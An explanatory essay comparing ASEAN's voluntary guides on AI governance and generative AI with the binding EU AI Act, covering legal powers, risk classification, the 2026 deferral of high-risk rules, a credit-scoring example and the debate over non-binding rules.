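# ASEAN's voluntary guide on AI governance and how it differs from the EU AI Act

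## ASEAN, the EU AI Act and how the guide was written

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and carries heavy fines. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has issued voluntary guides instead. Its digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the 2024 guide) on 2 February 2024. A supplement on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, followed on 17 January 2025 (the 2025 guide). Both guides recommend practices to companies and governments but create no legal duties or penalties.

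Policy preferences explain part of this difference. Much of it, though, comes from what each organisation has the legal power to do.

### Why ASEAN could not have passed an AI Act

ASEAN dates from 1967 and has its secretariat in Jakarta. It had ten members when the guides came out: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Timor-Leste has since become the eleventh.

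The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* contains ASEAN's founding rules and defines it as an "inter-governmental organisation". The heads of government meet at the ASEAN Summit, the supreme policy-making body. Below the Summit, ministers meet by subject, carry out its decisions and send recommendations upwards. The charter gives none of these bodies the power to make law for people or companies in the member states. ASEAN has no legislature either, and the charter's January 2026 reprint lists the region's inter-parliamentary assembly among ASEAN's "associated" entities.

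ASEAN makes decisions by consultation and consensus, so a single government can hold one up. If consensus fails, the ASEAN Summit may choose another way to decide. Serious breaches of the ASEAN Charter also go to the Summit, where the government at fault has a seat. The charter commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs and leaves them to pass whatever domestic legislation their obligations require. An ASEAN policy on AI therefore guides national rules and becomes law in a member state only if that state enacts it.

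ASEAN governments can still bind themselves by treaty, as they did when they signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November 2026. They could legally have made a treaty on AI in 2024, but ten governments with very different legal systems would have had to agree to it. The treaty would have placed obligations on those governments, and each would then have had to write its own rules for companies.

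The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, adopt them together. They adopted the AI Act as a regulation, so national parliaments don't have to copy it into domestic law. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, compared thirteen AI governance documents from international bodies, and the AI Act was the only regulation among them. They point out that an EU regulation binds private companies in the single market as well as governments, and that individuals can rely on it in ordinary national courts. Recommendations from bodies such as the OECD or UNESCO, by contrast, address governments and depend on their political commitment. ASEAN's guides resemble those recommendations in legal force, but they also address companies.

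Under the AI Act, national governments still set up the authorities that supervise most AI systems, and they decide the penalties within the Act's maximums.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The Act takes a risk-based approach. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and requires more safeguards for those that could do more harm.

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices outright. Social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or characteristics, is one of nine in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.
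- **High risk.** Software that sorts job applicants' CVs belongs here. Companies may sell and use such systems, but only if they meet requirements on matters such as documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight.
- **Limited risk.** These systems carry duties of transparency. A company whose system generates synthetic images, for example, has to mark the output as artificial.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act leaves these systems largely alone. A spam filter is the usual example.

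According to the Commission, most AI systems fall into the lower two risk levels. The Act mainly regulates high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit decisions. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of certain products under those laws, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery. The deadlines now differ for the two groups.

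General-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, are hard to classify by use because each can have many uses. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no chapter on these models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). The chapter regulates models by their capabilities and covers OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. Models that pose systemic risks face additional requirements, which Golpayegani and colleagues compare to those for high-risk systems. The Commission itself supervises this part of the law.

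The Act also applies to companies with no office in Europe. *Article 2*, as amended in 2026 and given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any provider (the Act's term for a developer) that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if people use the output of their systems in the EU. A recruitment firm in Manila that ranks candidates by algorithm for an employer in Munich would probably fall under the second rule, even if it never sold software in Europe. The Act can therefore bind Southeast Asian companies with European customers, whatever their own governments decide.

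*Article 99 Penalties*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets three tiers of fines. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties, carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3%. Giving false or incomplete information to the authorities carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. A group with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice. The European Commission's *Article 101* guidance gives a separate maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover for providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission fines these providers directly.

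### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates.

The main difficulty was technical standards. The Act's requirements are general, and a company that follows an official "harmonised standard" can presume that it complies. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

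Parliament approved the deferral on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It was enacted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the recitals, the legislators cited member states' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities, as well as the late standards, as reasons for the deferral. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk deadline would have passed. The timetable is now as follows.

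| Date | What applies from then | Date before the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | New rule |
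| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 |

Even after these dates, the high-risk rules will not apply to systems that were on the market before the relevant deadline, unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of older systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make them comply.

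The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), stressed that the Act's core requirements survive the amendment and that the bans and the duties for general-purpose models never paused. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, also finds that little has changed, but she disapproves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. That seems right for most high-risk systems, whose requirements are delayed but otherwise much the same. It is less accurate for industrial machinery, which moves out of the Act's main regime and into the EU's machinery law, and for staff training, where companies must now support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

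As of December 2026, the EU law binds companies on prohibited practices, general-purpose models and transparency. Because of the delay, its specific requirements for the uses that take up most of its text, such as hiring and lending, currently have no more legal force than ASEAN's recommendations. Kashyap (2026) points out in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that a deferral postpones only the AI-specific obligations, and that banks and hospitals remain subject to consumer protection, data protection and their own licensing rules throughout.

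### How ASEAN wrote its guides

The 2024 guide originated in the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, the bloc's programme for its digital economy. The masterplan's "Enabling Action 2.7" called for a regional policy to deliver best-practice guidance on AI governance and ethics, and nothing in its wording suggested a regional law.

In February 2023 ministers agreed that the region needed such a guide. The public learned little about it until June, when five officials described the work in Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code*. Singapore, which was due to chair the digital ministers' meeting in 2024, was leading the talks. The officials hoped to finish the draft around the end of the year. They wanted to balance the economic benefits of AI against its risks, and regional policymakers were especially worried that it could mass-produce misinformation. By June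 ChatGPT had been public for about half a year, and the EU's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), drafted the guide. IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* describes extensive consultations with member states, with the foreign partners of ASEAN's digital officials and with "key industry partners". The foreign partners include the EU, the United States and China.

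Singapore chaired the talks and also influenced the guide's content. It had published its own Model AI Governance Framework, whose second edition dates from January 2020, and the guide's template for assessing risk draws on a self-assessment tool from Singapore's data protection commission. The drafters consulted international texts too, and in the guide's introduction ASEAN names UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The EU guidelines were voluntary and came out two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the guide was partly influenced by an earlier, non-binding stage of European policy.

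The digital ministers endorsed the finished guide at their fourth meeting, in Singapore, on 2 February 2024. By coincidence, the EU approved the technical details of the AI Act the same day. The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, noted the timing in *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* and called the guide "a notable deviation" from the EU's approach. That description fits the contents of the two documents but is a little misleading about their history, because ASEAN had not been moving towards a European-style law and had no legislature that could have passed one.

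Under the terms the ministers endorsed, adoption is voluntary and the guide does not replace any existing or future national law. Governments may draw on it when they write their own policies. ASEAN also called it a "living document", which its sectoral bodies should review periodically with industry. Generative AI was an obvious subject for the first revision, because the guide is about "traditional" AI, such as systems that predict or classify, and deals with generative AI mainly by listing six risks and recommending further work. It also recommends a permanent group of officials from every member state to do that work.

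ASEAN set up its Working Group on AI Governance in March 2024, at a retreat of digital officials and telecommunications regulators in Phnom Penh, with IMDA as chair. The group advises ASEAN's senior digital officials, drafts regional frameworks and standards, commissions joint research and trains governments. It works closely with industry. Its June 2025 meeting in Singapore coincided with a Microsoft seminar, and its September meeting coincided with a course for policymakers that the group held with Google and a Singaporean university. Its mandate includes "implementation roadmaps" for accountability, but it has no authority over companies and cannot require a member state to act.

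The group's first major product was the 2025 guide, the Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI. ASEAN launched it in Bangkok on 17 January 2025, at the digital ministers' fifth meeting. The ministers also widened the group's remit there, and it now coordinates all of ASEAN's work on AI. The new guide supplements the 2024 one and is also voluntary. It covers the six risks from the earlier guide and also discusses the dangers that the most advanced models may pose.

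## What the two ASEAN guides recommend, compared with the EU AI Act

ASEAN wrote the 2024 guide mainly for companies, with two parts for governments near the end. It wrote the 2025 guide for policymakers and included few instructions for companies. The 2024 guide is therefore the closer counterpart to the EU AI Act.

### Scope and principles of the 2024 guide

The 2024 guide covers "traditional" AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, but ASEAN does not define the term, and the wording leaves unclear whether the guide covers such systems. The guide also does not keep strictly to traditional AI. One of the six organisations in its case studies, a Singapore government office, describes its rules for products that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

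The guide has seven principles. Transparency and explainability means telling people when AI contributes to a decision and explaining the result in terms they can follow. Fairness and equity calls for regular tests for bias. Security and safety covers attacks on a system and injuries it might cause. Human-centricity excludes designs that trick users, such as default settings that share their data. ASEAN's guidance on privacy and data governance points companies to existing data protection laws and names those of six member states. Accountability and integrity makes the deployer answerable for the system's decisions. Robustness and reliability means a system should cope with errors and unexpected input.

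ASEAN qualifies some of these principles. A company with a "black box" model, whose workings nobody can readily explain, may instead describe the effects of the model's decisions. Companies may also keep the workings of a fraud detector secret so that criminals cannot get around it.

### What companies should do

ASEAN divides its practical advice into four components. Under internal governance, it suggests an ethics board with members from law, technology and other fields, and a procedure for referring riskier projects to senior managers. It acknowledges that such a board may be too burdensome for a small company. The Singapore office provides an example of a lighter approach. Its teams can experiment freely with language models, but need approval from a central group before testing a product on outside users and again before full release.

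Another component, on human involvement in decisions, contains the guide's risk method. The operations management component covers five stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the system after release, and much of its advice concerns data. Companies should know where their data came from, whether it represents the people the system will affect, and whether any harmless-looking attribute is a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. Under the last component, communication, companies should tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, give them a way to complain, and consider letting them opt out.

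Annex A turns this advice into a template for a risk impact assessment, with 39 questions. Twenty-three concern operations, mainly data, bias and testing. Only one covers the probability and severity of harm, and another is about whether the system's expected benefits outweigh its costs. The template has no scores or pass mark, and companies decide which questions are relevant to them. They keep the completed form in their own files, and it may be useful if a customer or auditor later challenges a decision.

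### The risk method

The method has three steps.

1. **Rate the harm.** The company rates both the severity and the probability of harm. ASEAN suggests looking at effects on people's lives and livelihoods, their privacy and the integrity of markets, and at whether the harm is reversible. The threshold varies by sector. A hospital's diagnostic tool reaches "severe" sooner than an online shop's product recommendations.
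2. **Set the risk level.** The two ratings place the system at minimal, medium or high risk.
3. **Choose the degree of human involvement.** With a human-in-the-loop, the system only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses a prediction to make a diagnosis. With a human-over-the-loop, a person supervises and can step in, like the driver of a partly self-driving car. With a human-out-of-the-loop, the system acts alone and nobody can override it.

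ASEAN generally recommends a human in the loop where the severity and probability of harm are both high. Minimal-risk systems may run with little intervention. For medium risk, either full or supervisory control may be appropriate, depending on the system and the industry. ASEAN also warns that a person in the loop can come to approve outputs out of habit because the system is usually right.

ASEAN also considers whether human control is feasible. It accepts that a human-in-the-loop would be impractical in high-speed financial trading, where nobody can approve each order, and in driverless vehicles. This is realistic, but it lets a company relax human control because a system is fast, even if the system's errors could be severe.

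ASEAN defines its risk levels imprecisely. It plots severity of harm against probability of harm in a grid of four cells. It defines high-risk systems as those with "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm", and minimal-risk systems as those that are low on both. Read literally, these two definitions cover all four cells and leave none for medium risk.

| Severity | Probability | Risk level if either high rating is enough ("and/or") | Risk level if high risk requires both |
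|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| High | Low | High | Medium |
| Low | High | High | Medium |
| Low | Low | Minimal | Minimal |

An online shop's recommender is hard to classify by risk. It often suggests things the customer does not want, which usually causes mild annoyance. If every bad suggestion counts as a harm, the probability of harm is high. Under ASEAN's "and/or" wording, that alone makes the recommender a high-risk system that people should control closely. Yet ASEAN's own example of a human-out-of-the-loop system is an algorithm that recommends products to users without anyone screening its choices.

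ASEAN recommends a human-in-the-loop only when both ratings are high. This only partly removes the conflict, because the recommender drops to medium risk, which still calls for some supervision. A better solution is to read the grid as it is written, as a measure of the probability of harm rather than of error. Most bad suggestions harm nobody, so the recommender scores low on both axes and may run without human supervision. This is probably the intended reading, but it makes the result depend on what the company chooses to call harm. ASEAN itself points out that recommendations can do damage at scale, since the market could become more volatile if enough investors follow the same stock-picking tool.

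The EU AI Act avoids this problem for the uses in Annex III, because a use is either on the list or not. Shopping recommendations are not on it, so the shop has no high-risk duties however often its system makes mistakes. However, a harmful use that nobody foresaw stays outside the high-risk rules until the EU updates the list.

### Recommendations to governments

Part D of the 2024 guide recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote tools that help companies apply the guide, and educate the public. These are mostly industrial and education policies. The detailed suggestions include subsidised courses, open government data and "sandboxes", where researchers can test systems under supervision. ASEAN does not recommend that governments pass an AI law or set up an AI regulator.

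Part E, on regional action, led to the working group on AI governance and the 2025 guide. Part E also recommends collecting case studies from companies and public agencies.

### The 2025 guide on generative AI

The 2025 guide is even less like a rulebook. ASEAN addresses its recommendations to policymakers at the regional level and expressly leaves out recommendations to national ones. It starts from the six risks in the 2024 guide:

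- convincing mistakes, and the human-like way in which models present them
- false information and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential data
- bias that models pick up from their training data

The recommendations cover nine policy areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for public good. In each area, ASEAN lists things for itself "to explore".

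Accountability for generative AI is difficult because one company may train the model, another host it, and a third build the chatbot that customers use. ASEAN's 2025 guide suggests borrowing from cloud computing, where "shared responsibility" frameworks divide tasks between the service provider and the customer. It proposes forums where companies, regulators and civil society could work out a similar division, perhaps as a set of voluntary principles. The guide does not divide the responsibilities itself, whereas the EU AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers by law.

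ASEAN wants a common understanding of what counts as an AI incident and how companies should track and document one. It recommends drawing on the definitions of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and matching the amount of reporting to the severity of the incident. The guide does not require companies to report incidents, and it names no body to receive reports.

The proposals on testing are more specific to the region. ASEAN recommends common benchmarks that reflect Southeast Asian languages and cultures, and an agreed list of preferred testing tools. Regional benchmarks are useful because developers train many leading models mainly on English text, so a good result on an English-language safety test may be weak evidence of how safely the same model answers in Khmer or Lao. ASEAN also sees value in independent testing, but notes that the methods are unfinished and the region needs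 enough independent organisations to do the work.

Content provenance means establishing where a piece of text, sound or video came from. The main tools are digital watermarks and cryptographic records attached to a file. ASEAN warns that people can alter some watermarks and strip out identifying data, so it recommends backing the technology with policies and enforcement. ASEAN itself would share good practice and collect examples. EU law already requires synthetic content to be marked.

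The most advanced models get a single page, headed "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", which covers help with biological and other weapons, AI that escapes human control, and wider effects on jobs, privacy and energy use. In January 2025 ASEAN considered these dangers "not widespread" in the region and called for further study. The EU had already passed a law covering such models. ASEAN's reasoning is open to question, since people in Southeast Asia can use a dangerous model wherever its developer is based.

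The drafters drew on the EU AI Act, on American, British and Chinese policy documents, and on papers by Google, Meta and Microsoft. Accenture, the consulting firm, had an unusually large role. Its specialists advised on the guide, and its internal AI programme is one of the four case studies. The guide also uses Accenture's estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region through 2038, which deserves some caution because Accenture sells AI services.

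### A loan application under both regimes

Suppose a bank uses AI to score people who apply for personal loans.

Under ASEAN's 2024 guide, a bank decides for itself how risky its credit-scoring system is, so two banks could rate the same system differently and both claim to have followed the guide's method. Losing access to credit can affect a person's livelihood, and ASEAN mentions credit scoring among the uses that could perpetuate discrimination if companies manage them badly. A cautious bank would therefore rate the severity as high and have a loan officer make each decision. Another bank might reason that rejected applicants can try elsewhere, rate the risk as medium, and let the system decide under general supervision.

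Either bank should then document its risk assessment, using a template such as Annex A, record where its data came from, and compare results across demographic groups. It should also try to give applicants an explanation they can use. ASEAN's example is telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. ASEAN considers it reasonable to let a human review decisions that a system makes alone and that may significantly affect a person. The bank's own managers or ethics committee check whether it follows these recommendations. A bank that does nothing faces no consequence under the guide, although national data protection and banking laws still apply.

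EU legislators have already classified the system. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, in a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that Annex III includes AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of "natural persons", except for fraud detection. A system that scores only companies would so fall outside this entry. Another law firm, William Fry, reports that credit scoring counts as high-risk whatever else the system does, so the bank could not avoid the rules by building the score into a larger product.

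The system's provider has to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. That may be a software company, or the bank itself if it built the system. The bank also has a separate duty as deployer, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives banks and insurers as examples of companies that owe it. Before first use, the bank must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe:

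- how the bank will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm they could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The bank then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results on an official template. It must update the information if circumstances change.

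The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes in its recitals that, among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies are currently relevant only to biometric systems. The provider of a credit-scoring system therefore assesses its own compliance before the system goes into use. Unlike in Southeast Asia, though, a public authority learns the results of the bank's assessment and can act on a breach, if necessary with a fine.

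The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, so for now a European bank that does nothing to meet them faces no penalty under this part of the Act either. EU data protection law still applies, though.

### Where the regimes differ and where they overlap

ASEAN relies on companies to classify their own systems, while the EU starts from a legal list but leaves some room for self-assessment. A provider may conclude that a system in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see its reasoning, as the EU confirmed in the 2026 amendment. A Southeast Asian company that reaches the same conclusion under the ASEAN guide doesn't have to justify it to anyone.

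The 2024 guide also has no prohibited category. At its highest risk level, it recommends careful evaluation and strong human control, so in principle any use can go ahead. It advises against using AI maliciously or to deceive people, but this is ethical advice and does not ban any particular system. The difference could matter even for the loan example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that ordinary credit scoring is not the social scoring that the Act bans, provided that the bank does not rely on unrelated social data or treat people disproportionately. A bank that lowered applicants' scores because of who their friends are might therefore break the Act's ban, which already applies, whereas under the ASEAN guide this would be a fairness problem for the bank to manage.

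ASEAN pays more attention to local culture than the EU does. It asks companies to consider each country's norms and values when they assess risk, because a product or topic that is acceptable in one country may be unacceptable in another. It also asks them to allow for different levels of digital development, and suggests that they consider their own corporate values too. EU legislators wanted uniform rules, and in the recitals to the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) they tie the law to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and argue that diverging national rules would fragment the single market. ASEAN's flexibility suits a region with very different societies, but it gives a loan applicant no minimum protection that applies in every country. It also protects people poorly where local norms are the source of discrimination.

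Enforcement is the largest difference. No regulator checks whether a company follows the ASEAN guide, so any company can claim that it does.

The two regimes differ more in legal force than in principles, with the EU's bans as the main exception. Under Recital 7 of the Act, the rules on high-risk systems should take into account the same 2019 Ethics Guidelines that ASEAN's drafters consulted. ASEAN's Annex A template has questions on the system's purpose, the people it affects, human involvement, plans for when risk controls fail, and channels for feedback. The EU's fundamental rights assessment covers most of the same topics. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that filled in the ASEAN template honestly would already have much of the material it needed to use its system in Europe, but it would still have to analyse the effects on fundamental rights explicitly and notify an authority of the results.

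## The EU's push for alignment and the case for non-binding rules

The EU tried to persuade Asian governments to adopt binding AI rules like its own while the AI Act and ASEAN's guide were both still drafts. Most public information about this effort comes from two 2023 Reuters reports, which both rely partly on anonymous sources.

### What the EU asked for

BusinessWorld's *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries* reprints the first report of the EU's push, from July 2023. By then the EU and its member states had sent officials to discuss AI rules with at least ten Asian countries. Reuters named five of them, of which only Singapore and the Philippines belong to ASEAN. The EU wanted the Asian governments to place new duties on technology companies, including disclosing copyrighted and AI-generated content.

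Seven people close to the talks told Reuters that the response was lukewarm. Many governments preferred to wait or to write more flexible rules. An official in Singapore wanted to see how the technology developed first, and officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation might stifle innovation. These officials asked for anonymity because the talks were confidential.

Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, said the Europeans were working out how to get their regulation "copied, applicable and mirrored" abroad. Her model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. On a trip to South Korea and Japan, Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, predicted more vaguely that the EU's rules and those of countries such as Japan would end up fairly similar because the two sides shared the same values.

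The second report, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*, draws on a confidential draft of ASEAN's guide that Reuters read in October 2023. The draft included a request that companies take cultural differences into account, but no category of unacceptable risk. The final guide matches that description, so this part of the report is reliable. The evidence for ASEAN's motives is weaker because it comes from unnamed senior officials in three member states, who believed the EU had pushed for regulation before anyone fully understood the harms and benefits of AI.

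Reuters called ASEAN's approach a setback for the EU's push for "globally harmonised rules". A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU wanted "similar principles" but was "not seeking full harmonisation" because it was mindful of cultural differences. Van Huffelen appealed to human rights and thought the two sides could bridge their differences on basic principles. EU officials and lawmakers said they would keep discussing those principles with Southeast Asian governments.

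Whether the EU failed depends on which of these aims we attribute to it. It achieved very little of what van Huffelen described in the summer, because ASEAN copied neither the bans nor the penalties. It did fairly well by the Commission's standard, since ASEAN's drafters had drawn on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. The Commission may have lowered its ambitions between July and October, but the two remarks are weak evidence of this because they came from different speakers, and van Huffelen represented a single member state.

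### The Brussels effect

Van Huffelen was hoping for the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term in 2012, distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU standards everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running several. In the de jure form, other countries pass similar laws.

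The GDPR has influenced both companies and legislation outside the EU. ASEAN (2024) noted in a bulletin for businesses that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft offer GDPR protection to their users worldwide. The German broadcaster DW reported in *AI regulations* (2024) that Southeast Asian countries had copied much of the GDPR into their own legislation, and that many in the EU had expected ASEAN to follow the AI Act in the same way.

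In 2023, EU officials lobbied governments for the de jure form. They had no need to do so for the de facto form, which depends on companies' decisions and on how much those companies value European customers.

### What the two sides have said since

On 2 February 2024, the day ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the guide in Singapore, EU and ASEAN foreign ministers met in Brussels. The Council of the European Union's *24th EU-ASEAN Ministerial Meeting* (2024) reproduces their 37-paragraph joint statement, which does not mention AI.

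AI has since become a regular subject of cooperation. The EU contributed to the first ASEAN AI Summit in 2025, and the blocs' digital work plan for 2026 includes AI governance. When the foreign ministers met again in April 2026, they welcomed that plan and supported work towards non-binding digital trade principles, according to the Council of the European Union's *25th ASEAN-EU Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The ministers did not mention the AI Act in their passages on digital policy.

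The EU's dealings with individual countries follow the same pattern. It signed an arrangement on AI safety with Singapore in November 2024. A year later, their *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025), published by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, set out plans for exchanges on how to evaluate language models, again without naming the Act. In the Philippines, the EU is offering money. Virata (2026), in *P2.85-B EU digital cooperation to support AI*, reported the launch of a 2.85-billion-peso AI lab under Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme.

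These documents are consistent with a wider change in EU foreign policy. The European Commission's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025) lists the EU's competitiveness as its first objective, security as its second, and shaping global digital rules as its third. The UN-led initiative eTrade for all observed that the strategy plays down the Brussels effect and omits the AI Act.

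A joint statement contains only what both sides will sign, so the Act's absence from these texts shows that the EU did not win an endorsement of it. The EU may also have stopped asking for one publicly, though it may still be making the case for its law in private. *From Connectivity to Compliance*, by EIAS, a Brussels think tank on EU–Asia relations, argues that the Act can still serve as a "global baseline". Japan, by contrast, endorsed ASEAN's approach in the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026), in which the ministers expressly recognised both of ASEAN's guides.

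### ASEAN's arguments for voluntary rules

ASEAN's reasons are scattered across officials' remarks, its own publications and comments by sympathetic experts. They vary a good deal in strength.

The officials who spoke to Reuters argued that it was too early to regulate because nobody yet understood the technology's effects. The AI Act's history gives them some support, since legislators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. However, the argument is much weaker for familiar uses, such as lending and hiring. Lenders and employers can discriminate with quite simple software, and governments don't need to know what future models will do to regulate that. Fong (2024) points out in *From Paper to Practice*, a study for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, that criminals and propagandists already use AI. If a government waits for better evidence, people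 will continue to be harmed in the meantime.

The region's diversity is a better argument for non-binding rules. ASEAN includes liberal democracies and one-party communist states, and their laws on censorship, misinformation and hate speech differ widely. Thailand, for instance, has laws against criticising its monarchy. A regional rule on harmful AI-generated content would have had to define "harmful", and the ten governments would probably not have agreed on a definition.

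ASEAN members also differ widely in their capacity to enforce a law. Fong compares them using World Bank percentile ranks for 2021, in which a higher figure means stronger institutions. On the rule of law, high-income members averaged 89, upper-middle-income members averaged 57.5, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar each ranked below 30. Kan Min Yen, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told DW that strict rules could be too taxing for some of these governments to oversee. He described ASEAN's approach as "less specific" than the EU's rather than loose.

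These differences are an argument against a single regional law, but they do not rule out binding national ones. They also matter less for some rules than for others, since speech law, for example, has little to do with whether a bank should test its credit scores for bias. Fong agrees that a more ambitious regional project would have failed, but she still wants a minimum set of common safeguards because AI products cross borders easily. Weak institutions are a problem for voluntary rules too, because a government that cannot enforce an AI law is unlikely to notice when companies ignore a guide.

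Companies may also be moving faster than their regulators. Fong cites a 2023 survey by Cisco, the network equipment maker, of business leaders in organisations with at least 500 employees. In Indonesia, 71% considered their organisation fully or moderately prepared for AI, compared with 48% in Singapore. Yet Singapore's government scored far higher than Indonesia's on a separate readiness index. The respondents rated themselves, so the Indonesian figure may partly reflect confidence. If it is roughly right, some of the fastest adoption will happen where public oversight is weaker.

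Supporters of the guide also argue that compliance costs would deter investment. Technology executives told Reuters that a hands-off approach limited those costs and left more room for innovation. Simon Chesterman, an AI expert at the National University of Singapore, warned in DW that over-regulation could "constrain innovation or drive it elsewhere", a particular worry for small economies. The ASEAN Magazine's *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance* (2024) makes the same case on ASEAN's behalf and adds that companies gain freedom to experiment when they and local regulators settle the details.

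The claim is plausible, but these are predictions, and none of the speakers offered a figure for investment lost to AI rules elsewhere. Following voluntary rules also costs money. A company that follows the ASEAN guide properly needs people who understand risk, data and security, and Fong reports an estimated shortage of 2.7 million cybersecurity workers in the Asia-Pacific region. This would be hardest on small firms, because compliance tends to cost them more per employee. She suggests classifying risks by severity, as the EU does and Thailand had proposed to do, and phasing in safeguards accordingly. A risk-based law could cost most small firms less than trying to follow a general guide in full.

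ASEAN's business bulletin argues for "principle-based regulation", in which companies apply broad principles instead of following detailed instructions, and cites the GDPR as a successful example. But the GDPR is a binding law with heavy fines, so its success supports wording AI rules flexibly and does little to support making them voluntary.

Finally, existing laws cover much of what AI does. The executives who spoke to Reuters said local laws were complex enough without an AI act. Non-binding rules can work alongside these laws. Indonesia's circular on AI ethics, for example, is technically non-binding but refers to duties under binding laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics frameworks in SEA* (2025). Amending an existing law can also be quicker than drafting a new one. Fong suggests adding provisions on AI-generated content to copyright law,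 but warns that some member states lack the basic laws that such provisions would amend. The argument is therefore much stronger for Singapore than for the members with the least legislation, where people already have the least protection.

### Who uses the guides, and who can complain

All of these arguments depend on companies acting on voluntary advice, and there is little evidence on whether they do. No survey of companies that follow either guide appears to have been published, and ASEAN has released no such figures with its main progress reports. The statement that ASEAN (2026) issued after its digital ministers met in Hanoi in January is typical. The ministers noted that the working group's training and dialogue with industry build on the two guides, but gave no number of companies and no example of a changed practice. They also praised recommendations from a separate project with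 industry as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each government could pick what suited it. ASEAN's magazine does report that 80% of surveyed businesses in the region were in the early stages of adopting AI, but that measures demand for the technology, not for the guide.

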